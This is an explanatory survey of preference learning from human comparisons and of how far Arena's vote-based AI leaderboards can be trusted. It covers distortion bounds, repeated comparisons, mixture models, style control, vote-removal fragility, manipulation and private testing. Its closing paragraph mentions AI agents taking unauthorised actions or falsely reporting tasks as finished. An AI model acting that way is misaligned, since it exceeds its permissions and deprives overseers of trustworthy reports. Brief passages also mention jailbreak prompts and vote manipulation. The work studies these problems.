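Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, a neural network returns a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and win probabilities are calculated from these using Thurstone's general law with uncorrelated errors. A second version gives each response a probability for each of ten fixed score levels. The spread of the scores is meant to capture disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

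The researchers tested the method on judgements of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. With the simpler version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness judgements alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but 53% for the two together. The method had detected the conflict without labels for the two kinds of judgement.

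They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-level version did so in 13.4% when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. It predicted which answer people found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

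The test made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data. There, the prompt usually revealed which kind of judgement applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the other standard. Scoring answers by the bottom of the distribution also suits disagreements about harm better than disagreements about taste, where it would favour answers that nobody minds over answers that many people love. A wide spread doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

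### When the majority and the average disagree

Noisy choices contain some information about how strongly people feel, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Pooling the choices loses part of this information. Suppose each person chooses X over Y with probability σ(5 × gap), where the gap is how much more utility X gives them and 5 is the slope. X is better by 0.5 for 60% of people and worse by 0.9 for the other 40%.

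| Group | Gain from X | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 92.4% |
| 40% | −0.9 | 1.1% |
| Everyone | −0.06 | 55.9% |

X wins about 56% of comparisons, but Y's average utility is 0.06 higher. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with the same slope to the pooled choices would give X an advantage of 0.05. The minority's preference is almost twice as strong as the majority's, but the extra strength has little effect on their choices because a utility gap of 0.5 already moves the choice probability most of the way from 50% to its limit.

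With a slope of 1, the same people would choose Y, the item with the higher average utility, 51% of the time. The share of wins follows average utility more closely when people choose more erratically, because the logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps.

### How much utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by a method's distortion. For each population, they divide the highest average utility achievable with full knowledge of people's utilities by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. The distortion is the largest such ratio over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average utility. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same slope β.

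If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

F is the steepness of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average steepness between gaps of 0 and 1. For a slope of 5, F is 2.53, so each unit of utility affects the choices 2.53 times as much when it is split into many tiny gaps as when it is one large gap.

A population can come close to this limit when one of many possible answers is special. About 20% of people value the special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. With a slope of 5, the few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel, and every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but it can't be identified from the data. Any method can only guess, and with many answers it will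 almost always guess wrong.

The researchers also worked out the distortion of particular training methods, with and without a limit on how much the trained model may differ from the starting model.

| Method | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least F | at least F |
| Nash learning | F | F |
| RLHF and DPO | more than F, at most F² | can grow exponentially with β |

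Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee. For a slope of 5, F² is 6.42. For steep slopes, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning.

Limiting how far RLHF can move from the starting model can make its results much worse. Suppose 97% of people value answers P, Q and R at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value Q at 1 and the others at 0. With a slope of 5, Q wins 3.6% of its comparisons with R, while P wins only 3.2%. If R is 200 times as common in the comparisons as P or Q, these results largely determine the fitted scores, and Q scores higher than P. If the starting model almost never gives R and the limit keeps it that way, RLHF moves towards Q, whose average utility is 0.03, instead of P, whose average is 0.19. Nash learning picks P, which beats Q 71% of the time.

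This failure occurs only when the mix of answers in the comparisons is very different from the mix the starting model produces. Developers often collect comparisons between the starting model's own responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. But if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

The guarantees describe the worst population, and most populations should lose less. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, the slope is about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion is 2.34, which the researchers call quite reasonable. Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on what counts as zero utility. A drop in average utility from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a distortion of 2, but an equal drop from 0.9 to 0.8 gives only 1.125.

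### Asking the same person again

Extra comparisons from each person don't help a method that ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower limit F still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and every other rule that seldom chooses an item that loses to all the others. To do better, a method has to use how each person's answers relate to one another.

A second answer from each person can distinguish the divided population in the worked case from one in which everybody has a 55.9% chance of choosing X. Single answers look the same in both populations, but when each person answers twice, 51% choose X both times in the divided population and 31% do in the other. Average utility is higher for Y in the divided population and for X in the other.

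In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculate how many answers, d, each person must give about the same pair to find the average utility gap across people, if the number of people can be as large as necessary. They assume that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same known slope β and that repeated answers are independent. A person who chooses X with probability p then has a utility gap of log(p/(1 − p))/β.

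The obvious method estimates the gap between two items' utilities for each person by maximum likelihood, then averages the estimates. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the method caps estimated gaps at 1. This biases the average. If someone's true gap is 1, the cap removes overestimates but not underestimates, so the average estimate is too low by an amount proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of answers per person. Asking more people doesn't remove this bias. To rank two items whose average utilities differ by Δ, the method can therefore need on the order of 1/Δ² answers from each person, or 10,000 when Δ is 0.01.

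A better method uses the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p³, for example, is the probability that a person chooses X three times in a row, so three answers are enough to estimate the third term without bias. With d answers we can estimate the first d terms. If w of a person's answers favour X, the estimate is

(H(w) − H(d − w)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

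The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, because gaps of at most 1 keep p away from 0 and 1. Each person therefore needs to give only on the order of log(1/Δ) answers.

No method can improve on this order. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations with the same averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d will produce the same distribution of answers. Such populations can still differ in average utility, because the logarithm is not a polynomial, and one can favour X while the other favours Y. The largest possible difference in average utility between them shrinks exponentially with d, so detecting a difference of Δ takes at least on the order of log(1/Δ) answers.

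The hidden constants grow with the slope, and they affect how many answers are needed. In the worked case (Δ = 0.06, slope 5), the series method needs 32 answers per person before its average favours Y, while the obvious method needs only about 15. The logarithmic guarantee helps when differences are smaller or the population is less favourable.

Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that asks each person a random, usually small, number of questions and gives extra weight to the later terms of the series to make up for the people who never reach them. The maximum number of questions is still of order log(1/Δ), but the average stays constant as Δ shrinks. In simulations with differences between 0.002 and 0.06, the average was between 1 and 2.24 questions.

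Real collections rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a set of 240,000 votes on AI models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all subjects. Response times may be easier to collect, and they can indicate strength of preference because people often decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its model of how people decide, adding response times reduces the distortion to 1.

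Another way to use identities is to put each question to a panel that represents the whole population. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, average utility can be recovered from the panels that agree unanimously. In the worked case, each panel would have three people from the majority and two from the minority. The log odds that a unanimous panel favours X are 3 × 2.5 − 2 × 4.5 = −1.5. Dividing by five people and a slope of 5 gives −0.06, exactly the difference in average utility. But only about one panel in 1,900 would be unanimous, so nearly all the answers would be discarded. The researchers also prove that, with more than three types of people, any method like DPO that trains directly on panel answers must ignore every panel that disagrees if it is to find the right answer with unlimited data.

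### Finding the groups

A mixture model assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own scores. If group h makes up a share ω(h) of the population, the probability that a random person prefers i to j is

Σ ω(h) × σ(s(h, i) − s(h, j)),

where the sum runs over groups and s(h, i) is item i's score in group h. Analysts can sometimes recover the groups even from anonymous data. Two groups and five items require nine numbers, four score differences for each group and one share, and the five items supply ten win probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is generically identifiable. This means that unlimited data determine the groups for all but a vanishingly small set of exceptional cases.

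This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which need only one bad case. The population with the special answer is one of the exceptions, because it has just two groups and its choices do not determine their scores. Near an exception, the scores can be identified in principle, but doing so may take an enormous amount of data. The guarantee also requires exactly two groups, each following the Bradley–Terry model.

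Longer rankings make it easier to tell groups apart. *MoPLEx* (2026) gives an example with four responses. Half the people rank them A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only two or three of the responses, the data look the same as if half had ranked them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Rankings of all four distinguish the two cases. In general, some mixtures of k Plackett–Luce groups cannot be identified from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) concludes that analysts should be very careful when interpreting the groups they find, because quite different groups may fit the data equally well.

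If the records show who made each choice, analysts can sort people into groups directly. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, do this in three steps:

1. For each person, calculate every item's wins minus its losses.
2. Group people whose lists of net wins are similar, after keeping only the strongest patterns in the whole table.
3. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group.

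The first step matters most. With 100 items there are 4,950 possible comparisons, and each person makes so few of them that two people with the same tastes may have none in common. Net wins reduce each person's record to 100 numbers and average out much of the noise. Wu and colleagues prove that the method puts nearly everyone in the right group. If there are r groups and about as many people as items, each person has to make on the order of r² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The final fit still works if a few people are in the wrong group.

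The proof assumes groups of equal size whose scores are unrelated to one another. Real tastes may vary gradually instead of falling into distinct groups, but the method will still return as many groups as the analyst requests.

### One answer for everyone, or several?

When the system knows something about its users, giving different people different answers can beat any single policy. Suppose half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite preference. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while one that gives each half its favourite averages 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to this setting. The developer names the groups in advance, and one person may belong to several. With a single comparison per person, the method achieves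 the distortion limit F, or better, in every group at once. The data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets smaller.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method by using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group got about 93% of the utility that the best single policy for it could provide (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under ordinary Nash learning (1.28). If the named groups are unrelated to taste, the method can guarantee no more than a single policy does.

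Some decisions can't be split in this way. A prize needs one winner, and a chatbot may have no information about who is asking. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual preferences. Separate models also require more computing and storage, and each has less data to learn from.

If there has to be one answer, someone must decide how to combine people's utilities. The Bradley–Terry model limits the rules they can use, because people's choices reveal only differences in utility. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities changes none of their choices, but it can change who counts as worst off, so the choices can't determine which answer maximises the utility of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem, and they recommend weighting everyone equally.

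But equal weights mean little unless everyone's utilities are on the same scale, and choices don't show whether they are, either. Suppose Ann chooses X over Y 99% of the time and Ben chooses Y over X 73% of the time. If both have the same slope, Ann's preference is 4.6 times as strong as Ben's. But Ann may care no more than Ben and judge more carefully, which would give her a steeper slope. More answers would measure the 99% and the 73% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Gölz, Aiyer, Brodkey and their co-authors all assume one slope for everyone. If that is wrong, their "average utility" gives extra weight to people who choose consistently, and anyone can gain influence by answering more consistently.

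One response is to put each person's utilities on a common scale, for example by setting their least favourite item at 0 and their favourite at 1. This gives someone who barely cares as much weight as someone whose education depends on the answer. The percentiles behind the Borda score have the same drawback, which caused the problem in the Pell Grant example. But they also limit the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme could be quite dangerous. Outside evidence about what is at stake, such as how many students would miss out on a grant, may be a better guide to the weights than the comparisons.

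Shirali and colleagues consider the choice of weights a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to favour disadvantaged people. They suggest fitting a reward model for each type of person, taking a weighted average of the models' scores, and training the chatbot on the result. This takes more data and computation than fitting one model to everyone's comparisons, but the weights are explicit and can be changed without collecting the comparisons again.

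## How far can rankings of AI models by human votes be trusted?

The best-known ranking of AI models by human votes comes from Arena, a company and website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and say which is better. Arena uses these votes to score and rank the models, and the gap between two models' scores can be used to forecast the next vote between them.

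Arena's text leaderboard of November 22, 2026 covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up. On the chess rating scale that Arena uses, a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon led the fifteenth-place model by only 34 points, which means winning about 55% of the time.

### From a vote to a rank

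Arena first chooses which two models answer the prompt. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, at least one of the two must be publicly available, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, but Arena may adjust those chances. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of sampling new and leading models more often.

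A model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it. At that point its score has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, by the rule that the standard error is 2/√k after k comparisons. Confirming a 7-point lead would take about 19,000 votes for each of the two models.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes three main filters. One limits how often very common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, which affects less than 4%. The third, added in September 2025, removes votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

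Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its match-up appears, so that popular match-ups don't dominate the fit. Arena says this keeps its scores unbiased however it samples the models. But tests on these votes suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, and if it is, reweighting removes the bias only when voters have compared every pair. The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, and many older models left the site before newer ones arrived, so voters could not have compared them.

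A tie counts as half a win for each AI model, so the 51% above includes half of the ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard tie models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson on Arena's data and found errors above 10% in predicting ties. Letting each AI model have its own tendency to tie reduced these errors about a hundredfold.

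### Style control

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or attractively formatted. Arena corrects for this with what it calls style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model. The log odds that model i's answer beats model j's become

s(i) − s(j) + β(1) × z(1) + β(2) × z(2) + …,

where each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length, and each β measures how much that feature sways voters. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboard, fits the scores and these effects together. The same two models' answers differ in length from one prompt to the next, so the data can show whether the longer answer tends to win.

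Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers, and the extra length adds 0.2 to its log odds of winning. That model will win 55% of votes against the other. A plain Bradley–Terry fit would put it 35 points ahead, about the distance between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. With style control, the two models get the same score.

Style control is only right if style and quality are separate. A complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one, so style control may take away credit the model deserves. It also can't correct for features nobody measures, such as flattery.

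*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of adjustment to 2,038 votes between data analyses by AI agents. Reports with more figures and tables were more likely to win, even after allowing for which models had written them. The votes can't show whether these made the reports more useful or only more impressive.

Arena uses the same technique for other biases. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it interrupts with a comparison between two models. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

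### Scores, intervals and rank spreads

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each model's score. It uses these intervals to work out each model's range of plausible ranks, which it calls a rank spread. It counts one model as clearly better than another only if their intervals don't overlap.

The table applies the rule to the ten leading models in a sample ranking that LMArena published with its code, and shows the top four.

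| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118–1,131 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082–1,114 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078–1,108 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073–1,086 | 2–9 |

OpenAI's o3 has a more precise score than Grok 4, but it has the widest rank spread in the table because several other models have almost the same score as o3. Spreads are much wider in small categories. In one with 51,497 votes and 176 models, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked an xAI model first based on 377 votes, with a rank spread of 1 to 23.

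### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to remove to change the leader. Nobody can try every possibility, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs of votes alone. The researchers used a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores and find the two closest models on either side of the cut-off, such as first and second place.
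2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote counted slightly less.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead, up to a fixed limit.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, try the next-closest pair.

Because of the last step, any change the method reports is real. But the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also work, so its counts are upper limits on the number of votes needed.

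In an early sample of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to move one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, past another version. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score 19 times as far as a win.

The researchers ran the same test on other collections of votes and on two sports.

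| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language-model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
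| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Basketball rankings are almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, so the problem isn't limited to chatbots or careless voters. Tennis rankings look sturdier only because there were so few matches, which makes each one a larger percentage of the total. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions, is more robust because of its expert judges and careful prompts. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and a clear gap between the top two would also make its ranking more robust.

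### Why a narrow interval is not enough

A confidence interval shows how much a score might have differed if another random sample of people had voted. The researchers chose which votes to remove based on their effect, not at random.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 5,150 of 10,000 votes. The 95% interval for X's win rate runs from 50.5% to 52.5%, so X is clearly ahead. Yet removing 301 of X's wins, 3% of the votes, would put Y ahead. With a million votes split in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 51.4% and 51.6%, but removing 3% of the votes could still reverse the order. Collecting more votes reduces random error, but it doesn't change the share of votes that would have to be removed to reverse a narrow lead.

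The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds. If two votes out of 57,477 can reverse the order of two models, those models were practically tied, and a careful reader of the intervals around their scores would not have trusted the order.

Rankings can change even when they take uncertainty into account, which is more worrying. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards on which one model was the sole leader based on uncertainty intervals, but lost that status after they removed a small fraction of the votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a stricter test, requiring the lower-ranked model to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but on several datasets changing at most 5% of the results was still enough.

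The worst case, in which exactly the most damaging votes are removed, doesn't happen in practice. Arena's filters remove a share of votes thousands of times as large as the worst case does, and when Arena began applying them more consistently in January 2026, it reported only minimal changes in the rankings. The worst case is a reason to ignore small gaps between models, but it doesn't show that the whole order is arbitrary.

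### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wants to promote a model can add votes more easily than they can remove other people's. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and others in which a few hundred dishonest votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names gives only limited protection. Other researchers found that attackers can often recognise a model from its answers. Careless votes also affect rankings. In another study, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

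Proposed defences include requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns. Arena's filters for arbitrary voters and for questions about a model's identity address part of the problem. A patient attacker whose votes look normal would be harder to catch, and it takes fewer false votes to reorder the leading models when their scores are close.

### The dispute over private testing

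A developer can also gain an advantage without false votes by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

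Picking the version with the highest score favours lucky versions as well as good ones. If 50 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes, the top score would be about 14 points too high by chance alone. With 27 versions and 1,000 votes each, it would be about 22 points too high.

In its reply, Arena pointed out that the paper's figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. Arena itself estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Even 11 points is more than the 7 that separated first and second place in November 2026.

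Arena also argued that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. This is true if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters. Meta had customised a version of Llama 4 Maverick to appeal to human voters, and that version did well on the leaderboard. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

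In LMArena's sample ranking, the customised version of Maverick ranked ninth, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 161st and the public version of Maverick ranked 260th. Some of that difference may come from style control, which the sample ranking did not use.

Singh and colleagues also objected that large companies receive more of the data. They estimated that Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9%, which is close to the paper's combined 38.6% for its two open categories.

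This data may help developers tailor models to Arena. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge. The experiment shows that such training can work, but it didn't measure how much the training would change human votes.

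"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that 205 of 243 public models had been removed from the comparisons, although the official list of removed models included only 47. A removed model's score depends on the prompts and opponents it faced before removal. If the prompts change, that score may no longer be comparable with a new model's.

Arena has acted on some of the criticism. It now keeps a public list of retired models, and if it tested a model privately before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But developers may still test several private versions, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Willison complained that in its first response, Arena skipped the most interesting point, which was that companies could pick their best result and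 quietly withdraw the rest. The preliminary label reduces the effect of luck, but readers still can't see how many versions a developer withdrew.

### A ranking with something for everyone

Even a perfectly honest and precise ranking may serve some users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models. Sixty per cent of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, so a user from the smaller group who tries the top three models will find only the three they like least.

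The researchers propose a condition called local stability. A top k is locally stable if, for each model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k models in the list. In the example, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which is more than a third, so the list fails. A pluralistic leaderboard should meet the condition for every k.

Pairwise totals are not enough to check this, because the researchers describe a second population with the same 60–40 split on every pair, in which everybody's favourite is a, b or c. Arena would need several answers from each person to tell the two populations apart. The proposed method asks each user for a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k. It builds the list in rounds, each adding models for people whom the earlier choices serve badly.

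The proven guarantee is weak. For a set of k models, it limits the share of users who prefer some excluded model to a little over 16/k, so it is informative only when k is more than 16. For a full ranking, the limit is about four times as high.

The method did much better in simulations. The researchers took 20 leading models and 20 prompt categories from Arena's data, and for each category simulated a group of users whose rankings cluster around that category's Bradley–Terry ranking. When the clusters were tight, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five, while the new rankings met it for every k. But real Arena users rarely answer enough questions for the method to work.

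### Several rankings instead of one

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, suggest publishing a small portfolio of rankings. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, one using all the votes and the rest using votes for particular languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. A ranking "covers" a vote if the probability it gives the actual winner of winning meets a chosen threshold. The simplest version of their method picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes.

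Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking. This is weak evidence that voters fall into five groups, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, without anyone having to say in advance which one applies. Two rankings with large gaps between neighbours, one the exact reverse of the other, would cover every vote even if people had voted at random.

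The researchers also tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, too few to estimate 51 differences between scores. Scores fitted to so little data tend to be extreme, which may explain part of the much wider spread of scores the researchers found within language groups.

A fairer test would be to choose a ranking based on the prompt's language and task, then measure its log loss on new votes. Separate rankings are sensible because a model can be better in one language than in another. Arena already publishes them for eight occupational fields and for the 5.5% of prompts that are expert-level. Readers who know what they need a model for can use one of these, though the uncertainty intervals are wider.

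### What the votes measure

Arena's votes are evidence of what its visitors prefer on the prompts they choose to enter. The mix of prompts can change even when the models don't. For example, including votes from interrupted chats added longer and harder prompts and more coding.

Voters can prefer a wrong answer, because they often can't tell whether an answer is true, or don't check. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial reason to criticise free voting, and disagreement on matters of taste doesn't show that the voters were wrong. But in one case, a confident answer won even though it had made up details about a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. Sun and colleagues found a related difference between human voters and three language models that judged 500 of the pairs in their study. The human voters more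 often chose reports with more figures and pages, while the language models put more emphasis on validation and on whether the numbers were consistent.

The votes are an even weaker guide to safety. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions will probably prefer an answer that provides them to a refusal. A vote between two answers also can't show what a model does when it works alone for an hour with access to someone's files. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to measure how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely report that a task is finished.
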